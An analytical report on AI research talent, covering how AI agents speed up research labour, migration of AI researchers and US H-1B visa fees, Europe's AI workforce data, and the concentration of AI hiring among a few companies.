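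Claude was rating its own contribution, and the figures come from one company, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error. The share of work Claude leads can't be read directly as a share of researchers. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, the staff could do at most 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work. The real gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead.

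The number of researchers may matter less than it did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, a country with many chips but few researchers could buy much of the labour it lacks. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

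On the other reading, the few people who make those choices matter more, because each of them now directs far more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. If the same holds for research, losing one excellent research director could harm a country more than it used to, but a headcount would still fall by only one.

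On both readings, routine research labour is getting cheaper. They differ on whether AI will also learn to choose good problems. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when its own researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the company deliberately picked bad human decisions, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. But the improvement over five months suggests that the human advantage may not last.

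Even very cheap research labour would not speed up progress in proportion, because experiments still need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety organisation, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. If progress rises with a fixed power of research labour, that power is:

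log 2 / log 5 = 0.43

Doubling research labour would then raise the pace by about 35% (2^0.43 = 1.35). Redwood Research also discusses an estimate by Anthropic, which implies that research labour would have to be sped up about 40 times to double progress. That gives an exponent of 0.19 and a gain of 14% from doubling labour. Hiring twice as many people would probably achieve less than either figure, since adding people creates coordination work that speeding up existing researchers does not.

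There is some evidence that progress has already sped up. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. That doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* took up that question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) warns that such data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off, because experts start from different assumptions about how research works.

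AI assistance changes international comparisons only if researchers in some countries get more help than those in others. If AI made every researcher four times as productive, China's three-to-one lead in active researchers would stay the same. If it made American researchers four times as productive and Chinese researchers only a third more productive, the lead would disappear (10,000 × 4 ≈ 30,000 × 1.33). Such differences are plausible because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, as CSET points out, and because running thousands of agents takes a lot of chips. The differences could be as large between two companies in San Francisco as between the United States and China.

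## Dependence on a few countries, cities and employers

When most of the people who can build AI work in a few places and for a few companies, others come to depend on those places and companies. The United States depends on researchers who trained abroad. Many other countries depend on the United States for AI systems and for the best jobs in the field. People everywhere, including Americans, depend on a handful of companies that build the leading models. A policy that eases one of these dependences can worsen another. Expensive work visas, for example, might reduce the foreign share of the American workforce, but they would favour the employers rich enough to pay for them.

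### How quickly does a fall in migration shrink a workforce?

The United States' net flow of authors and inventors was apparently 324.6 people a month at the 2022 peak and 26.0 a month in 2025, according to a rough calculation from Zeki's figures published by Stanford HAI.

The stock changes from one year to the next like this:

Stock next year = stock this year + net migration + new entrants − people who leave the field

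At the 2022 rate of 324.6 people a month, migration adds 3,895 people a year, or 1.8% of the country's 220,520 authors and inventors. At the 2025 rate, it adds 312 a year, or 0.14%. The table shows how this difference builds up if new entrants exactly replace the people who leave the field.

| Years from 2025 | Stock at the 2022 rate | Stock at the 2025 rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224,415 | 220,832 | 1.6% |
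| 5 | 239,996 | 222,080 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 259,472 | 223,640 | 13.8% |

A 92% fall in the flow therefore reduces the stock by less than 2% in the first year, because the stock built up over decades of training and migration. Domestic growth could easily hide a loss of that size.

The make-up of the workforce changes slowly too. According to interface, 67% of top AI researchers at American institutions come from abroad. Suppose 5% of them leave the field each year, newcomers replace them, and the foreign share among newcomers suddenly halves to 33.5%. After *t* years:

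Foreign share = 33.5% + 33.5% × 0.95^*t*

It would still be 59% after five years and 54% after ten.

Universities would notice much sooner, because their research groups are made up largely of students who leave within a few years. Foreigners receive over half of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics, and 67% of master's degrees in AI-related software subjects. Zeki may miss many of these students, since one who moves to California before taking a first job might never be counted as an arrival. The United States therefore probably depends on foreign students more than the net flow suggests.

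### American visa rules since 2025

The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners sponsored by an employer. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). In September 2025 President Trump announced an additional $100,000 fee. According to interface, it also covers extensions of existing visas, but reports of the later court case describe a fee on new visas.

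Twenty states challenged the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, voided it in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He ruled that it amounted to an unlawful tax (Accounting Today, *Trump's $100K H-1B visa fee rejected*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend his ruling on 24 July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, Reuters, 2026).

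The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments due by 24 September, according to a blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Trump also extended the original fee to 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). Anderson (2026) pointed out in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the courts were blocking the fee when Trump renewed it. They were still blocking it in late September.

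If the fee takes effect, it will burden some employers more than others. The median American salary for software professionals is $131,450, according to interface. Spread over the three years of a first H-1B visa, the $100,000 fee would equal about 25% of that salary, but only 3% of the salary of a researcher paid $1 million a year. A leading AI company could easily absorb the cost, but a start-up might stop hiring from abroad.

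The administration also stopped issuing student visas to nationals of certain countries and proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students may stay. interface expects those limits to close off the programme that lets graduates work for up to 36 months after their studies.

No figure yet isolates the effect of any of this on AI workers. Arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%, but these figures cover students in every subject. interface attributes the fall partly to cuts in science funding. It also found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data. Those data end in September 2025, the month Trump announced the H-1B fee, so the fee can't have caused this shift. The share of American workers who switched to a job abroad had been rising since 2021, from just under 3%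 to nearly 6%.

An earlier policy offers better evidence that host governments can drive researchers away. In 2018 the United States began the China Initiative, a programme of espionage investigations, and departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75%, according to interface. Even an increase of that size has a modest effect on the number who remain. If 2% of a group left each year before, for example, 3.5% would leave after a 75% rise.

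### Where Europe's AI workers trained

For *Talent in, talent out*, interface used data from Revelio Labs, a firm that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements. The study identified about 1.6 million AI workers in 84 countries among the 616 million people in the data in September 2025. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used each profile to classify the person as an AI-literate professional, a software or data specialist, or an AI researcher or engineer.

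The model agreed with human judgement on 80% of 100 test profiles, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. According to interface, the national totals are more reliable than the individual labels. That is true if the errors cancel out, but they may not when one group is much larger than another. Germany, for example, has about 75,000 software and data specialists and 17,000 researchers and engineers. If the model wrongly classified 10% of the specialists as researchers or engineers, they would make up 7,500 of the 17,000.

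interface measures size by headcount and density by AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States and India have the largest workforces, with China missing from the data. Singapore has the highest density, at 6.94, followed in Europe by Ireland (4.19), Switzerland (3.25) and Luxembourg (3.18). Israel, which leads LinkedIn's ranking, has 3.10. Dividing by all inhabitants instead of LinkedIn members removes the advantage of countries where mostly professionals use the site.

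By interface's count, Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI workers, more than twice as many as any American city and about 13% of everyone counted. But interface also says that India accounts for just over 16% of the global AI workforce, or about 260,000 people, which would leave only about 50,000 for Hyderabad, Delhi, Pune and the rest of the country. That seems too few, so the two figures probably rest on different definitions or weights.

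Like MacroPolo, interface used the country of a worker's first degree to estimate where they came from. This method is more reliable for India, where under 0.5% of undergraduates are foreign, than for the United Kingdom, where 18% are. Europe relies largely on its own graduates. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are four of the five most common training countries for the European Union's AI workforce. Graduates of Indian universities made up 8.3% of that workforce in 2025, up from 7.7% in April 2024.

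Individual European countries depend more on workers from abroad than Europe as a whole does, though many of these workers are other Europeans. About half of Germany's AI workers and nearly two-thirds of Switzerland's took their first degree in another country. Both shares fell over the period, and the think tank interface suggests that investment in domestic AI education is working.

Some of the changes look too fast for that. If nobody leaves and every additional worker comes from one training country, the workforce must grow by at least this much to produce a given rise in that country's share:

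Growth needed = (new share − old share) / (100% − new share)

| Workforce | Country of first degree | April 2024 | September 2025 | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | India | 15.6% | 19.0% | 4% |
| Germany | Germany | 46.0% | 49.8% | 8% |
| United Arab Emirates | India | 28.2% | 33.4% | 8% |
| Ireland | India | 21.9% | 29.8% | 11% |
| Finland | Finland | 50.2% | 59.1% | 22% |

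Growth of 4% or 8% in 17 months is plausible in this field. Finland's figure is harder to believe, because its AI workforce would have had to grow by more than a fifth, with Finnish graduates filling every new job. Less growth would have been needed if foreign workers left. A change in which profiles Revelio collected could also explain much of the rise. New degree programmes could hardly have produced so many experienced workers in that time.

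interface also argues that Europe is drawing on a narrow pool of people. By this it means the small number of women, not the mix of nationalities. In the EU countries it studied, women are on average 36.7% of AI-literate professionals, 24.9% of software and data specialists and 20.9% of researchers and engineers. In Germany, which has about 109,000 unfilled IT jobs, women's share of researchers and engineers fell from 21.4% to 19.3%.

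Women's current shares support the argument better than the changes in those shares do. interface reports that the gap between women's share of all German workers and their share of AI workers widened by 4.1 points. But women's share fell by 1.5 points in the first group, 0.3 in the second and 2.1 in the third, which lowers their overall share by less than 1 point if the groups keep their present sizes. A large change in the groups' relative sizes or a change in who was counted could account for the rest. The potential gain from recruiting more women is large either way. Germany would have 61% more AI researchers and engineers if it had as many women as men in those jobs and no fewer men.

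### Countries that train people and lose them

Gaining or losing the same number of people affects a small workforce more than a large one. The table shows annual gains and losses calculated from Zeki's 2025 figures, as published by Stanford HAI.

| Country | Authors and inventors | Net flow in a year | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 | +1.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 | +1.0% |
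| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +0.2% |
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.1% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.3% |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −0.4% |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | −0.5% |

Losses in 2025 were small everywhere, but India's losses probably peaked at around 300 people a month, or about 3,600 a year. That is 7% of its present stock and a larger share of its stock at the time, whereas a similar gain at the American peak was less than 2% of the American stock.

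Zeki's data include no African country, so they can't show the effects of emigration where it may do the most harm. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that emigration weakens research in countries that already lack computers, specialised teachers and reliable internet access. Local employers can't match salaries abroad. These countries then import systems trained mainly on Western data, which may suit their languages and conditions badly. As evidence of emigration, Okolo and Raji cite MacroPolo's finding that 42% of top-tier researchers work abroad. But that figure covers all countries, including rich ones, and most of the researchers counted were Chinese, Indian, American or European. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require data on African and Latin American graduates.

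People can also work for a foreign hub without leaving their own country. Bengaluru has more than 880 "global capability centres", which are offices that multinational companies run for their own use. The state government of Karnataka, where Bengaluru is located, advertises a median software salary of $12,000, about an eleventh of the American figure. An engineer in one of these offices counts towards India's AI talent in every dataset, but a company in California or Washington state may decide what they work on.

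### A few employers

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, measured how unevenly AI hires were distributed among companies. They used Revelio's employment records for 2010 to 2022 and identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms, such as "machine learning". A move from an AI job at one listed company to any job at another counted as an AI hire for the second company. They did this separately for companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

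They then ranked the companies that had made at least one such hire in 2022.

| Headquarters | Share of AI hires, bottom 80% of companies | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| Europe | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Southeast Asia | 44.2% | 55.8% |

Hiring had become more concentrated over time. With the three regions combined, the top tenth of companies made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose from 0.60 to 0.79. For *n* companies it is:

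*G* = sum of the differences in hires over all ordered pairs of companies / (2 × *n*² × average hires)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all companies hire equally and close to 1 when one company hires nearly everyone. If four companies hire one person each and a fifth hires 16, the coefficient is 120 / (2 × 25 × 4) = 0.6.

Large companies do most of the hiring in any field, and AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022. For non-AI workers, the top tenth of companies made about 83% of hires and the Gini coefficient was about 0.89 throughout.

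Some of the rise may also simply reflect the growing number of hires. In 2010, only eight listed companies in Southeast Asia made any AI hires, and each made the same number, so the coefficient was 0. When most companies hire one or two people, none can be far ahead of the others. As the number of hires grows, big employers can move further ahead. This may also explain part of the difference between Southeast Asia and the United States in 2022.

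Li and colleagues' stronger evidence for a lasting advantage is that past hiring attracts more hiring. They estimated:

Rate of new AI hires ∝ (past AI hires)^α

The exponent α was 1.05 in the United States, 1.04 in Europe and 1.24 in Southeast Asia, compared with about 0.97 for other workers. An American company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would make about 11 times as many new ones (10^1.046), and one in Southeast Asia about 17 times as many. Companies that attract AI workers for reasons other than their past hiring, such as high pay, would produce the same pattern.

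The group of leading companies nevertheless changes often. Li and colleagues scored companies with PageRank, which gives most credit for hiring from companies that are themselves central. In the American AI network, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders can still break in. But the top tenth of the American AI network included about 225 companies in 2022, so the top five could be stable even if companies near the bottom of the group change often. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the ranking that year.

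The study's data also end just as generative AI took off, and it leaves out much of the field. It doesn't count graduates taking their first job, universities or unlisted companies, which in 2022 included OpenAI and Anthropic. Model releases give a better idea of dependence on those companies. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Together they released 43, compared with 50 credited to the United States that year, so dependence on the United States at the frontier is largely dependence on about four companies. Alibaba alone released 11 of China's 30.

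### Should governments spread AI talent out?

Supporters of spreading AI talent worry about resilience, bargaining power and fairness. A country with no AI workers has little choice when a foreign company raises prices or withdraws a product. A region without AI employers loses its graduates and the taxes they would have paid. Okolo and Raji add that people who don't help build AI have little say in the rules that govern it.

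The main argument against spreading researchers out is that they do better in large clusters. Moretti's estimate for inventors implies that splitting one cluster of 10,000 people into ten of 1,000 would lower each person's output by about 14% (10^−0.066 = 0.86). A laboratory with only three specialists in training large models would also struggle if two resigned, and ten such laboratories may each have too few chips to train a large model.

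Whether resilience is worth the lost output depends on what could go wrong. Suppose a hub has a 2% chance each year of being knocked out. A country with a single hub loses everything in one year out of 50, on average. With ten hubs that fail independently, the chance of losing half of them in the same year is less than one in a million. Spreading lowers average output, because the ten hubs produce 14% less in a normal year and each is just as likely to fail. Like insurance, it makes sense if losing everything at once would be far worse than losing a little every year.

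The calculation depends on the hubs failing independently. Spreading researchers from San Francisco to Texas and Ohio protects against an earthquake but not a national visa rule, which affects all three places. Spreading them across countries protects against a visa rule. Neither helps with a chip shortage, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the same four companies employ people in more countries, the new host countries gain jobs and experience but not much bargaining power.

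Governments that want more talent at home mostly pay for training or try to attract people. Under its national AI programme, launched in 2024, India plans to train 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. The doctoral students alone outnumber India's net loss of authors and inventors in 2025. The Netherlands, Germany and Ireland offer foreign specialists tax breaks and language courses. The African Union's 2024 strategy calls for building local expertise. Someone persuaded by the productivity argument would instead concentrate research money in a few large centres and make it easier for people to move there. For the United States, that means cheaper and faster visas.

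The evidence that any of these policies work is weak. The analysis by interface compares countries before and after new measures, but not with similar countries that took no action, and some of its examples count against the policies. France relaxed a tax on employers who hire from outside the EU, yet visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025. China has kept many more of its graduates since 2019, but its recruitment schemes may explain only part of the increase, because its universities and companies improved over the same period and the United States became less welcoming.

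Retaining talent is also not enough to create a rival centre. The Netherlands retains international graduates at about twice the European average rate and has the EU's highest density of AI researchers and engineers. But Dutch companies raise less venture capital than the European average, and most of it goes to early-stage firms. An engineer who wants to work on a very large model may still have to join a foreign company.
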